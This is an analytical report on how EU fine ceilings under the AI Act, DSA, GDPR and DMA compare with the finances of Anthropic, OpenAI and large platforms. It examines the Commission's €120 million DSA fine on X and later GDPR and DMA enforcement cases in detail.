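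The two first-day valuations imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares. The lower count probably leaves out a class of non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners are the main holders of this class, and 财联社 reports that Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of the company and Google about 13 percent. Their combined stake roughly equals the missing 5 billion shares. The non-voting shares differ from ordinary shares only in voting and conversion rights, so a valuation of the whole company should include them. That makes $1.75 trillion the better figure.

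EconoTimes describes $1.25 trillion as OpenAI's latest reduced valuation target. Investors have not necessarily bought shares at that price. If they insisted on a lower one, the ceiling would be a larger share of the valuation but the same amount in dollars.

Anthropic's share price shows how unstable this measure can be. According to EconoTimes, the shares rose from roughly $82 in late November to more than $110 on 1 December. Across 18 billion shares, the rise added about $500 billion to the company's valuation in a week. A ceiling of $1.5 billion would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.08 percent of the valuation, though neither the law nor Anthropic's turnover had changed.

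The ceiling is also small compared with ordinary daily changes in Anthropic's market value. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) reports a 6.3 percent rise in the share price on 3 December. Even on the lower share count, that rise added more than $90 billion, about 60 times the ceiling Anthropic is likely to face in 2027. Shareholders would hardly notice the direct cost of a fine, although they might react more strongly to the reasons for it or to an order that came with it.

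### Valuation is not cash

Companies pay fines from cash, so a fine that is tiny relative to a company's valuation could still be hard for it to pay. This is less of a concern for Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A fine of $1.5 billion would be about 1 percent of that amount. After September, Anthropic's listing and the accompanying share sale to business partners produced $119.5 billion before expenses, most of it for Anthropic itself.

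OpenAI's finances are tighter. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that the company was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the target. A $1 billion fine would equal 5 percent of that round, and a $2 billion DSA fine would equal 10 percent. Because OpenAI depends on new investment, this comparison is more useful than the 0.08 percent of its valuation.

### Turnover is not profit

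A company spends most of its turnover on wages, computing and other costs. A fine of 3 percent of turnover equals 0.03/m of a year's operating profit, where m is the company's operating margin (operating profit as a share of turnover). A company with a margin of 30 percent would lose a tenth of that profit, and one with a margin of 3 percent would lose all of it.

Alphabet's operating profit for 2025 was about $129 billion and Meta's was about $83 billion. A fine at the AI Act's ceiling would equal 9 percent of that profit for Alphabet and 7 percent for Meta. Alphabet's ceiling is 88 times Anthropic's in dollars, but Alphabet could pay it with about five weeks' operating profit.

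Anthropic has no comparable profit. Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, despite a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and another loss of $567 million for the third quarter. The loss for the nine months was therefore about $1.3 billion, and a fine of $1.5 billion would more than double it.

Anthropic looks healthier on other measures. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and certain charges for charitable donations, was 15 percent in the third quarter. At that margin, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would take a fifth of the adjusted profit. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that the company's operations brought in about $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after spending on equipment. The company could certainly have paid a $1.5 billion fine, but the fine would have taken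 more than 40 percent of that cash.

Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to what it can afford. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times revenue. Most of that loss involved no spending. In the first half alone, $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic recorded the charge because investors thought the company was worth more.

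OpenAI's losses are mostly operating losses. Dina reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $118 million a day. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the same quarter, presumably because it includes costs that the adjusted figure excludes. A fine of $1 billion would equal eight or nine days of the adjusted loss.

A fine may be harder on a company that is losing money, because it cannot pay out of profits and has to use its reserves or raise more money. But OpenAI's investors already finance losses of this size every quarter, and one more billion might not change their plans. If funding dries up, a fine that OpenAI could absorb easily in a good year might arrive when it is already cutting costs.

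The DSA's maximum daily payment is small by comparison, at about $4.6 million for OpenAI based on its likely 2026 turnover. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss averaged about that much per hour in the third quarter.

### Compared with spending on compute

Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run the models, is the largest expense for frontier developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, so its current ceiling of $138 million equals about a week of that spending.

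The company's future commitments are far larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that they total $900.9 billion, mostly for compute and supporting infrastructure. A fine of $1.5 billion would be 0.17 percent of that. This comparison overstates the difference, because Anthropic will spread its payments over almost two decades but would pay the fine once.

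The fairer comparison is with the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. A $1.5 billion fine would be about 2 percent of that, or eight days of payments. It would also be less than the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which costs more than compute booked years ahead. Better planning of its data centre contracts could plausibly save Anthropic more in a year than the largest fine would cost.

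These commitments also limit how freely Anthropic can use its cash. Of the $630 billion in infrastructure deals that Tully counted in the October prospectus, 70 percent by value were non-cancellable. If sales fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for capacity it did not need. Any fine would add to those payments, and its ceiling would be based on the previous year's higher turnover.

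## The €120 million fine against X

The Commission has not yet fined an AI developer, so the closest evidence of how it uses a percentage ceiling comes from the DSA, which caps fines at 6 percent of turnover. It imposed the first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, ordering the social network X to pay €120 million for breaching three transparency duties. The fine was probably about 80 percent of the ceiling if only X's own turnover counts, and about 14 percent if the turnover of other companies controlled by Elon Musk counts as well. The Commission's view is that each breach has its own ceiling, which would reduce both shares by two thirds.

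The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, which has a Republican majority, released the decision after subpoenaing it. The Commission published the decision in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

### The three breaches

X has had to meet the DSA's duties for very large platforms since 28 August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 and sent its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes three breaches that had each lasted at least 27 months and were still ongoing.

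The fine partly concerned the blue checkmark. From 2009 Twitter, now X, gave this badge to well-known people after confirming their identity. Within two weeks of buying the company in October 2022, Elon Musk began selling the badge for $7.99 a month. Impostors posing as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly appeared so quickly that X paused the scheme after two days. X later resumed sales with extra requirements, but human reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The Commission objected that X kept the old badge and the word "verified" without reliably verifying anyone, but it did not demand that X stop selling the badge.

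The second breach concerned X's public archive of advertisements. Users had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period, and could not search by an advertisement's content or by who had paid for it. Each report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because the tool made the browser wait through 100 checks of two seconds each. Fabbri also cites a French study that found that only 58 percent of the advertisements shown to a sample of users were in the archive. The Commission's own research supported this finding.

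The third was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May of that year it had rejected 95.8 percent of applications. It rejected some researchers because they were based outside the EU, although their projects concerned risks within it. Its terms of service also banned scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages.

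X replied that it had acted in good faith, that the rules were vague and that the Commission had given no guidance. The Commission answered that a company has to work out what a new law requires before the law takes effect, and that X had almost two decades of experience giving researchers data. It found that X had acted intentionally or at least negligently, but did not decide which.

### How the Commission set the amount

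The Commission fined X €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access. It considered the checkmark the most serious breach because it deceived users directly, while the other two mainly harmed researchers and supervisors. Obstructing researchers also made other breaches harder to detect, which may explain why that fine was slightly higher than the one for the archive.

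The Commission counted X's reach against it when setting the fine. X had about 95 million monthly users in the EU in April 2025, more than twice the threshold for a very large platform. The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and treated the newness of the DSA as a reason for a lower fine.

The decision ranks the breaches but does not show how the Commission arrived at the amounts. It states no starting sum, no percentage for gravity and no discount for novelty. The Commission relied on competition cases in which the EU courts accepted that, when it has no fining guidelines, it need only identify the factors it considered.

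The Commission also considered X's possible financial gains, but did not estimate them. At the original price and the exchange rate in the decision, a subscriber paid about €199 over 27 months. About 226,000 EU subscribers would therefore have paid X €45 million, the amount of the checkmark fine. Some of them would have subscribed for other features, so this is only a rough guide to what X gained from the breach.

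The decision has four addressees: X's Irish company, its parent X Holdings, xAI's holding company and Musk. They are jointly liable, so the Commission can demand the full fine from any of them, including Musk personally.

### How much of the ceiling the Commission used

X argued that only its Irish subsidiary's turnover should count. The Commission counted the whole group that Musk controls, relying on a definition in Article 3 of the DSA that ties "turnover" to the EU's merger rules. Those rules add up the sales of companies under common control. This definition supports counting the whole group more strongly than the wording of Article 74 does alone.

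However, the Commission did not know the group's turnover. X supplied only a confidential figure for X Holdings and ignored the request for the rest. The Commission could have demanded the missing figures by formal decision, backed by daily penalty payments, but it fined X without them.

The estimates below therefore rest on two assumptions about turnover in 2024:

- **X alone:** $2.7 billion, the figure in press reports, or about €2.5 billion. This fits the Commission's statement that the three fines together stay below 6 percent of X Holdings' turnover, which must therefore exceed €2 billion.
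- **The wider group:** $16 billion, or about €14.8 billion. This adds roughly $13 billion for SpaceX, based on outside estimates, and small amounts for xAI, Neuralink and The Boring Company.

| | Fine | Share of the ceiling, X alone (€150 million) | Share of the ceiling, wider group (€887 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmark | €45 million | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| Advertising archive | €35 million | 23 percent | 4 percent |
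| Researchers' access | €40 million | 27 percent | 5 percent |
| Total, against one ceiling | €120 million | 80 percent | 14 percent |
| Total, against three ceilings | €120 million | 27 percent | 5 percent |

In its preliminary findings, the Commission named the companies in the wider group, which did not include Tesla, where Musk is a minority shareholder. The final decision refers to the "single economic unit" controlled by Musk without listing every company in it. If that unit consists only of X and xAI, the shares are close to those for X alone, because xAI had little revenue in 2024.

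According to the decision, the 6 percent ceiling applies to each breach separately. The Commission nevertheless noted that the total stayed within a single ceiling based on X Holdings' turnover. The amount would therefore be lawful even if the EU courts rejected both separate ceilings and the use of the wider group's turnover, as long as they accepted X Holdings' turnover. Keeping the total within that single ceiling may well have reduced the fine, in which case X benefited from withholding the group's figures.

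### Later DSA fines

The Commission has since fined two Chinese-owned marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, over illegal products. Both fines are larger in euros than X's. The table compares each total fine with a single 6 percent ceiling, using rough annual turnover for the marketplaces' parent groups, PDD Holdings and Alibaba.

| Platform | Fine | Turnover assumed | Share of turnover | Share of the ceiling used |
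|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | €14.8 billion (wider group) | 0.8 percent | 14 percent |
| | | €2.5 billion (X alone) | 4.8 percent | 80 percent |
| Temu, 2026 | €200 million | €50 billion | 0.4 percent | 7 percent |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | €125 billion | 0.4 percent | 7 percent |

AliExpress received the largest DSA fine so far. Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that counterfeit clothing, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after being flagged, and that the site's recommendations promoted illegal products. These failings did more direct harm to consumers than X's poor advertising archive, yet the fine was a smaller share of the group's turnover than X's fine was of its turnover.

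Temu's fine led to a plan that the Commission accepted on 26 October, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported. Temu promised to analyse the risks specific to its marketplace and review whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

Three weeks later the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu for doing too little to reduce the risks. Rijo (2026) explains in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* that Temu penalised individual shops but not the traders behind them, who could keep selling through other shops. A second fine would show how much weight the Commission gives to recurrence, which played no part in X's case. Temu could answer that it is accused of a different breach.

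The Commission has also issued preliminary findings against TikTok (European Commission, 2026) and against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Neither case has yet led to a fine.

### Was the fine fair, too low or unjustified?

The Commission maintains that the fine is proportionate and large enough to deter. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the fine in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) as proof that the law "can bite" despite political pressure. Fabbri calls such fines "small-scale" and argues that large platforms probably fear them less than exposure of their internal workings.

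The US government condemned the fine. Fortune's *Elon Musk X fined 140 million by EU for breaching digital regulations* (2025) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio likened it to an attack on the American people and that Musk agreed. Musk also threatened to respond against the individuals responsible. Two weeks after the fine, Rubio announced visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four disinformation researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Decision Behind 120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*. He said the restrictions targeted a "global censorship-industrial complex".

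Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee also consider the penalty unjustified. They claimed that the Commission had punished X for changing its checkmark and for resisting "misinformation pseudoscientists" (Salcedo, 2026, *EU's Fine Against X Criticized by House Judiciary Republicans*). They dismissed the problems with the advertising archive as a "minor technicality" used as a pretext (Brussels Signal, 2026, *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine*).

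The decision gives little support to the charge of censorship, because X can comply with all three findings without removing any posts. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, see the charge as part of a longer campaign to portray all EU digital regulation as censorship. The critics have a stronger case when they object to how little the Commission disclosed about how it calculated the fine, or to fining a company under rules that no court had yet interpreted.

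Some observers may suspect that the Commission kept the fine low to avoid a clash with Washington. The New York Times had reported in April 2025 that the fine could exceed $1 billion. The Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against European digital rules, so the Commission had a political reason for restraint.

But there is no direct evidence that the Commission gave way, and its caution about X's turnover explains the lower sum at least as well. A $1 billion fine would have been impossible on X's turnover alone, even with a separate ceiling for each of the three breaches. The later fines against Temu and AliExpress do not settle the matter either. X's total fine was a larger share of its group's turnover than theirs, but it covered three breaches, and each individual fine was only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the turnover of X's group.

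Cooperation may also have mattered. Slaughter and May's *X fined 120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act* notes that the Commission closed a case over TikTok's advertising library without a fine because the company agreed to change its design. X might have avoided at least the fine for its own advertising archive by doing the same.

### Payment and the court challenge

The fine was due three months after X received the decision. A company that appeals must still pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee by the deadline. It is unclear which of these X did.

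Three cases reached the General Court on 16 February 2026: one from X's Irish company and X Holdings, one from xAI's holding company and one from Musk. Alliance Defending Freedom International, a campaign group that supports X's case, describes it in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) as the first challenge to a DSA fine. The General Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

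EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the holding company's eight arguments. The company denies that it is a provider of X and rejects the use of competition law to make it liable for other companies. It disputes the Commission's interpretation of all three duties. It also claims that the Commission denied it full access to the file, gave inadequate reasons for the fine and ignored the novelty of the breaches.

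The claim about novelty looks weak because the decision lists novelty as a mitigating factor. The company can still fairly ask how much that lowered the fine. A better argument is that the Commission fined the holding company for a period before it existed. The breaches began in August 2023, and the holding company acquired X only in March 2025. If the court agrees, it could reduce the holding company's liability and still leave X and Musk owing the full €120 million.

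X complained that the Commission's strict rules on viewing and quoting documents undermined its defence (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026, *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*). Other platforms will watch this dispute over access to evidence.

### What X has changed, and what remains open

X displayed a banner about its checkmark policies from May to September 2025, but the Commission did not think this ended the deception. In its decision, the Commission told X to stop calling accounts verified without a reliable check, to explain the badge more prominently and to stop misleadingly boosting posts from accounts that have it. X had until spring 2026 to comply, but it is unclear how far it has done so.

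X has until January 2027 to carry out its action plan for the other two breaches. In its decision, the Commission had asked X to let users search its archive by several criteria at once, give qualified researchers prompt and free access, and stop banning them from scraping. It is too early to judge whether access has improved.

The wider investigation that the Commission opened in December 2023 also covers illegal content and information manipulation, and was still under way in January 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). That month the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the network. It then opened a separate case over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, and extended the 2023 investigation to X's use of Grok to recommend posts. Neither inquiry had led to a fine by early December.

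The Grok case is closer to the AI Act's concerns than the checkmark case is. It will test whether the Commission treats harm caused by an AI system as more serious than a lack of transparency.

### What the case suggests about AI Act fines

The first AI developers to face a fine will probably ask for the same allowance for novelty, and the Commission would find it awkward to refuse. The AI Act's duties for model providers are newer than the DSA's were in 2025, and there is less agreement on what counts as adequate testing than on how to build a searchable archive. The argument will weaken with each further decision.

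The Commission may also try to apply a separate 3 percent ceiling to each breach of the AI Act. A developer with three breaches would then face a combined ceiling of 9 percent. Article 101 does not settle the point, so a ruling on X's fine would be useful guidance if it addressed separate ceilings.

The case is less helpful on whose turnover counts. The Commission relied on the DSA's definition of turnover and its lack of a definition of "provider". The AI Act has no such definition of turnover, but it does define "provider", so even if the Commission wins against X, a model developer could argue that the judgment does not apply to it.

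The case is most relevant to breaches such as missing documentation or an inadequate summary of training data, which, like X's breaches, mainly harm outsiders trying to scrutinise a company. Even for these, it gives only a wide range, since the individual fines were between 4 and 30 percent of the ceiling, depending mostly on the turnover assumed. If OpenAI's ceiling in 2027 is about $1 billion, the same percentages would mean a fine of $40 million to $300 million for each breach.

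The case offers hardly any guide to the size of a fine for failing to control a systemic risk. Proving such a failure would also require different evidence. The Commission could time searches of the archive and read X's terms of service from outside the company, but to show that a developer tested a model badly, it would probably need internal records or access to the model.

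## Fines under the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act

The DSA has produced only three fines, so fines under two older laws show more about how regulators use a percentage ceiling. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018, and the DMA has bound the largest platforms since March 2024. The DMA has a much higher ceiling than the GDPR, but the Commission's DMA fines have been far smaller relative to turnover than GDPR fines. Courts have overturned some of the GDPR fines, however, and Ireland's regulator, which imposed the largest, has collected almost none of the money.

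### The ceilings

The GDPR has two levels of fine, and the higher amount applies at each:

- 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, for breaching the basic principles (such as having a legal basis for using personal data), people's rights over their data or the rules on sending data outside the EU, and for disobeying a regulator's order;
- 2 percent or €10 million, for breaching mostly organisational duties, such as keeping data secure and reporting leaks.

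At both levels the percentage is higher than the fixed amount once turnover exceeds €500 million, as it is under Article 101 of the AI Act. National authorities impose the fines. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the case, so Ireland and Luxembourg have handled many of the large fines. If other authorities object to the lead authority's draft decision, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, can settle the dispute with a binding decision.

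The DMA applies only to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated. Under Article 30 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. The Act sets no fixed amount. The ceiling rises to 20 percent if the gatekeeper commits a similar breach involving the same service within eight years of an earlier decision. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules at least three times in eight years also risks structural remedies, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act*. These could include selling part of its business.

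### The main fines compared

The table converts dollar turnover into euros at the average rate for the year. The figures for ByteDance (TikTok's parent) and OpenAI are based on press reports, and the OpenAI figures vary widely.

| Company and subject | Fine | Turnover | Share of turnover | Share of the ceiling used | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | | | | | |
| Amazon, targeted advertising, July 2021 | €746 million | €338 billion | 0.22 percent | 6 percent | Annulled in March 2026; new decision in preparation |
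| Meta, data transfers to the US, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | €111 billion | 1.1 percent | 27 percent | Under appeal |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT, December 2024 | €15 million | €0.9 billion to €1.5 billion | 1.0 to 1.7 percent | 25 to 42 percent | Reportedly annulled in March 2026 |
| TikTok, data transfers to China, May 2025 | €530 million | €143 billion | 0.37 percent | 9 percent | Under appeal |
| **DMA** | | | | | |
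| Apple, App Store, April 2025 | €500 million | €361 billion | 0.14 percent | 1.4 percent | Appealed |
| Meta, pay or consent, April 2025 | €200 million | €152 billion | 0.13 percent | 1.3 percent | Appealed |
| Google, Search, July 2026 | €460 million | €357 billion | 0.13 percent | 1.3 percent | Google was considering an appeal in July 2026 |
| Google, Play store, July 2026 | €430 million | €357 billion | 0.12 percent | 1.2 percent | As above |

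Meta's fines under the two laws give the clearest comparison because they involve the same company. As a share of turnover, its DMA fine was about an eighth of its GDPR fine, although the DMA's ceiling is two and a half times as high. A ceiling is evidently a poor predictor of the fine a regulator will impose.

OpenAI's €15 million fine is the only one in the table for an AI model. The Italian data protection authority found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, and had no proper age checks. The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. The fine was the smallest in euros but among the largest relative to turnover, because OpenAI was still small in 2023. It would have been about 0.1 percent of the company's reported turnover in 2025.

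### How data protection authorities calculate a fine

The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on calculating fines in May 2023. They have five steps:

1. The authority works out which conduct it is punishing and whether this amounts to one infringement or several.
2. It sets a starting amount, based on the applicable ceiling, the seriousness of the infringement and the size of the company.
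3. It raises or lowers that amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, such as earlier breaches or efforts to limit the damage.
4. It checks that the result does not exceed the ceiling.
5. It asks whether the fine is effective, dissuasive and proportionate, and adjusts it if necessary.

The second step, which sets the starting amount, matters most. The starting amount is up to 10 percent of the ceiling for an infringement of low seriousness, 10 to 20 percent for medium and 20 to 100 percent for high. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a GDPR ceiling of €400 million, so its starting amount for an infringement of high seriousness would be between €80 million and €400 million. For smaller companies, the authority can reduce the starting amount, to as little as 0.2 percent of the original figure if turnover is €2 million or less.

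The guidelines therefore tie the fine to the ceiling, although the top band is so wide that it leaves the authority a lot of freedom. The seriousness band can matter a great deal, as it did in Meta's case. The Irish regulator had not proposed a fine for the data transfers, but other authorities objected, and in April 2023 the EDPB instructed it to impose one with a starting amount of 20 to 100 percent of the ceiling. The ceiling was about €4.4 billion, so this meant at least €890 million before any adjustment. The final fine of €1.2 billion was still near the bottom of the range.

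Neither the AI Act nor the DMA has comparable guidelines. If the Commission applied these bands to model providers, the starting amount of the fine for a serious breach by a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would be at least €60 million, or 20 percent of its €300 million ceiling.

### How the Commission arrived at its DMA fines

The Commission relied on gravity and duration in setting all four DMA fines. Its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) also cites recurrence, which is another factor listed in DMA Article 30. Beyond these factors, the Commission has wide discretion to set the amount below the ceiling, as Steptoe's *The Commission's first noncompliance decisions under the DMA* explains.

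The 153-page decision on Google Search concerns Google giving its own services, such as flight and hotel listings, more prominence than rivals' similar services. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the Commission's reasoning on the fine. The Commission classified the duration of 28 months as medium and found no aggravating circumstances. The one factor it counted in Google's favour was that the decision was among the first under the DMA. It called a fine of 0.13 percent of turnover proportionate.

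Google's parent company, Alphabet, argued that the Commission had not shown any harm to rivals or users. The Commission answered that it did not have to, since the DMA lists gravity, duration and recurrence as factors in setting a fine, but not effects. Not having to show harm makes a fine easier to justify, but it also removes an obvious basis for a large one. A regulator that measured the harm, or the company's gain, could argue that the fine should exceed that amount.

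Alphabet also argued that the Commission should not fine companies in novel cases, citing several competition decisions in which it had imposed no fine. The Commission distinguished each decision and treated novelty only as a reason for a lower fine. It made the same allowance for Meta, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, and for X under the DSA.

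All four fines fall between 0.12 and 0.14 percent of turnover, although the breaches varied widely in length. Meta's lasted about eight months, Apple's more than 13 and Google's 28. Relative to turnover, Meta paid more than three times as much per month of breach as Google did over Search. Such similar percentages suggest that the Commission had a rough figure in mind and adjusted it only slightly for each case, although it may have considered Meta's breach more serious.

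The Commission has imposed much larger fines under competition law than under the DMA, although both have the same 10 percent ceiling. Macfarlanes' *Brussels vs Big Tech* contrasts the 2025 DMA fines with the 2024 fines for abuse of dominance, which were €1.84 billion for Apple and €797 million for Meta. Apple's 2024 fine concerned substantially the same conduct as its DMA fine. Nearly all of it was a €1.8 billion lump sum that the Commission added specifically for deterrence. The Commission has not added a similar sum to any DMA fine.

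Novelty probably explains part of the difference, and political caution may too. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reported that the decisions against Google came a day before the White House was expected to announce new tariffs, and that the US Trade Representative had warned the EU to stop penalising American technology companies. But the fines of April 2025 were already at the same level, so that particular warning cannot explain the pattern.

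### How Amazon's fine fell

In 2021, Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, imposed the largest GDPR fine at the time on Amazon. The CNPD found that Amazon had no valid legal basis for using customers' data to target advertising. It ordered the company to change its practices and set a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay. A court of first instance upheld the whole decision in March 2025.

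On 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court, which hears appeals, annulled the decision and sent the case back, but it confirmed most of the breaches. PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) explains that the court annulled the fine because the CNPD had skipped two steps.

First, the CNPD had never asked whether Amazon was at fault. It accepted that the breaches were unintentional and treated this as a reason to reduce the fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which also settled whose turnover counts under the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine only an intentional or negligent breach. The ruling applied to the CNPD's decision, taken more than two years earlier, because such rulings clarify what the law has meant from the start. The Administrative Court could not decide the question of fault itself, because Amazon would then have lost the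 chance to contest a finding of negligence at first instance.

The second omission concerned proportionality. The CNPD had set the amount of the fine without considering whether a warning or an order would have been enough. It had treated fines as the normal consequence of a breach, whereas the GDPR requires authorities to choose among several measures.

The court also set aside one alleged breach, concerning the right to object to the use of personal data, because the CNPD first raised it as a separate charge in the final decision, giving Amazon no opportunity to answer it.

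The CNPD is now working on a new decision. Its president, Tine Larsen, told RTL Lëtzebuerg in August that it was examining negligence and proportionality, and that it was too early to say when it would decide (*No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof*, 2026). Any new fine could be much smaller, since Amazon now complies with the rules. In December 2025, a French court cut a separate fine on Amazon's warehouse business from €32 million to €15 million after a similar analysis.

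Amazon's fine was exceptionally large for Luxembourg. The CNPD's six fines in 2025 ranged from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). Amazon's was more than 4,000 times the largest of these.

Under the AI Act, the Commission is less likely to make the CNPD's first mistake, because Article 101 expressly requires intention or negligence. The Commission has also made such a finding before, in the Google Search decision, where it found that Alphabet "could not have been unaware" of the breach, citing the wording of the law and repeated meetings with the company. An AI developer that had discussed its safety tests with the AI Office for a year could face the same argument.

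### What Ireland has collected

By the start of 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.04 billion in GDPR fines since 2020. It had collected about €20 million of that, or half a percent. Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn account for almost all of the unpaid amount.

Irish procedure is the main reason fines remain uncollected. A company has 28 days to appeal, and the Irish regulator cannot collect the fine while the appeal is pending. Even if the company does not appeal, a court must confirm the fine first. Most of the money the regulator has collected came from a single €17 million fine on Meta.

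Many of the appeals also stalled while the Court of Justice considered whether a company could sue the EDPB directly over a binding decision. In February 2026, the Court ruled in a case brought by WhatsApp that companies can. The ruling settled the procedural question but lets companies contest the same fine in a second court, so collection may not get much faster.

The Commission is in a much stronger position to collect its fines. A company must pay or guarantee a DMA fine within three months, even if it appeals, as with X's fine under the DSA. Late payment carries interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate. Ireland's record is therefore a poor guide to whether the Commission could collect a fine from an AI developer, though it matters for GDPR fines on the same companies.

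### Meta's data transfers

When the Irish regulator imposed a record fine on Meta in 2023, it also ordered the company to suspend transfers of European Facebook users' data to the United States within five months, and to stop unlawfully storing the data already there within six months. The problem was that American intelligence agencies could access the data without safeguards equivalent to those in EU law.

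Meta never had to stop the transfers because it joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a new agreement with the United States that gave companies a fresh legal basis for such transfers. The Commission approved the framework in July 2023, before either deadline.

Meta could not change American surveillance law, so it would be unfair to say that it simply ignored the €1.2 billion fine. It had warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could not transfer data, and the orders threatened it with far greater losses than the fine did. The orders may have added some urgency to the negotiations between governments, but those had begun well before the decision.

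The Irish regulator also gave TikTok six months to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR or suspend them, but an Irish court put that order on hold during the appeal, so the transfers are continuing. In July 2025 the regulator opened a second inquiry, after TikTok admitted that it had stored some European data on servers in China, contrary to what it had told investigators.

### Meta's pay-or-consent model

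From November 2023, Meta offered European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying a monthly subscription and agreeing to personalised advertising. The Commission objected that users who refused to let Meta combine their data should have a free alternative that used less of it.

The investigation, and perhaps the prospect of a much larger fine, had some effect on Meta before it was fined. The Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, and Meta made its first big change that November, when it introduced a free version with less personalised advertising. The €200 million fine of April 2025 covered only the months before that change, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*.

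The fine itself seems to have achieved less. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* reported that the fine had failed to bring Facebook and Instagram into compliance and that the Commission was demanding further changes. Barczentewicz writes in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that the published decision left open whether the November 2024 version was lawful. Meta could therefore say it did not know exactly what it had to do.

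In December 2025 Meta agreed to present the choice differently, and users began to see the new version in January 2026. Meta had by then owed the fine for months and its amount was fixed, so the pressure to change came from the Commission's order to comply and its threat of daily penalty payments.

The sums also support this explanation. Meta earned roughly $38 billion in Europe in 2024, so the fine equalled about two days of its European revenue. Daily payments at the maximum rate would have reached €200 million in less than ten days. Meta has continued to contest the fine, and sued in the General Court on 4 July 2025 (Gupta, *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*).

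### Apple's steering rules

Apple has long restricted steering, the practice of app developers telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. The DMA requires gatekeepers to allow steering free of charge, though they may charge a fee for bringing a developer a new customer.

In its 2025 decision against Apple (*Case DMA.100109*), the European Commission examined three sets of terms: those that predated the DMA, those Apple introduced in March 2024 to comply with it, and special terms for music streaming apps. It found that none of them complied. Apple had announced further changes in August 2024, six weeks after the preliminary findings, but had not put them into effect when the Commission fined it eight months later.

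By then Apple had received the €1.84 billion competition fine for similar restrictions on music apps. That fine was nearly four times the DMA fine, and Apple responded with terms that the Commission also found unlawful. Apple was appealing against that decision as well, so it may have hoped to get the money back without changing its rules further.

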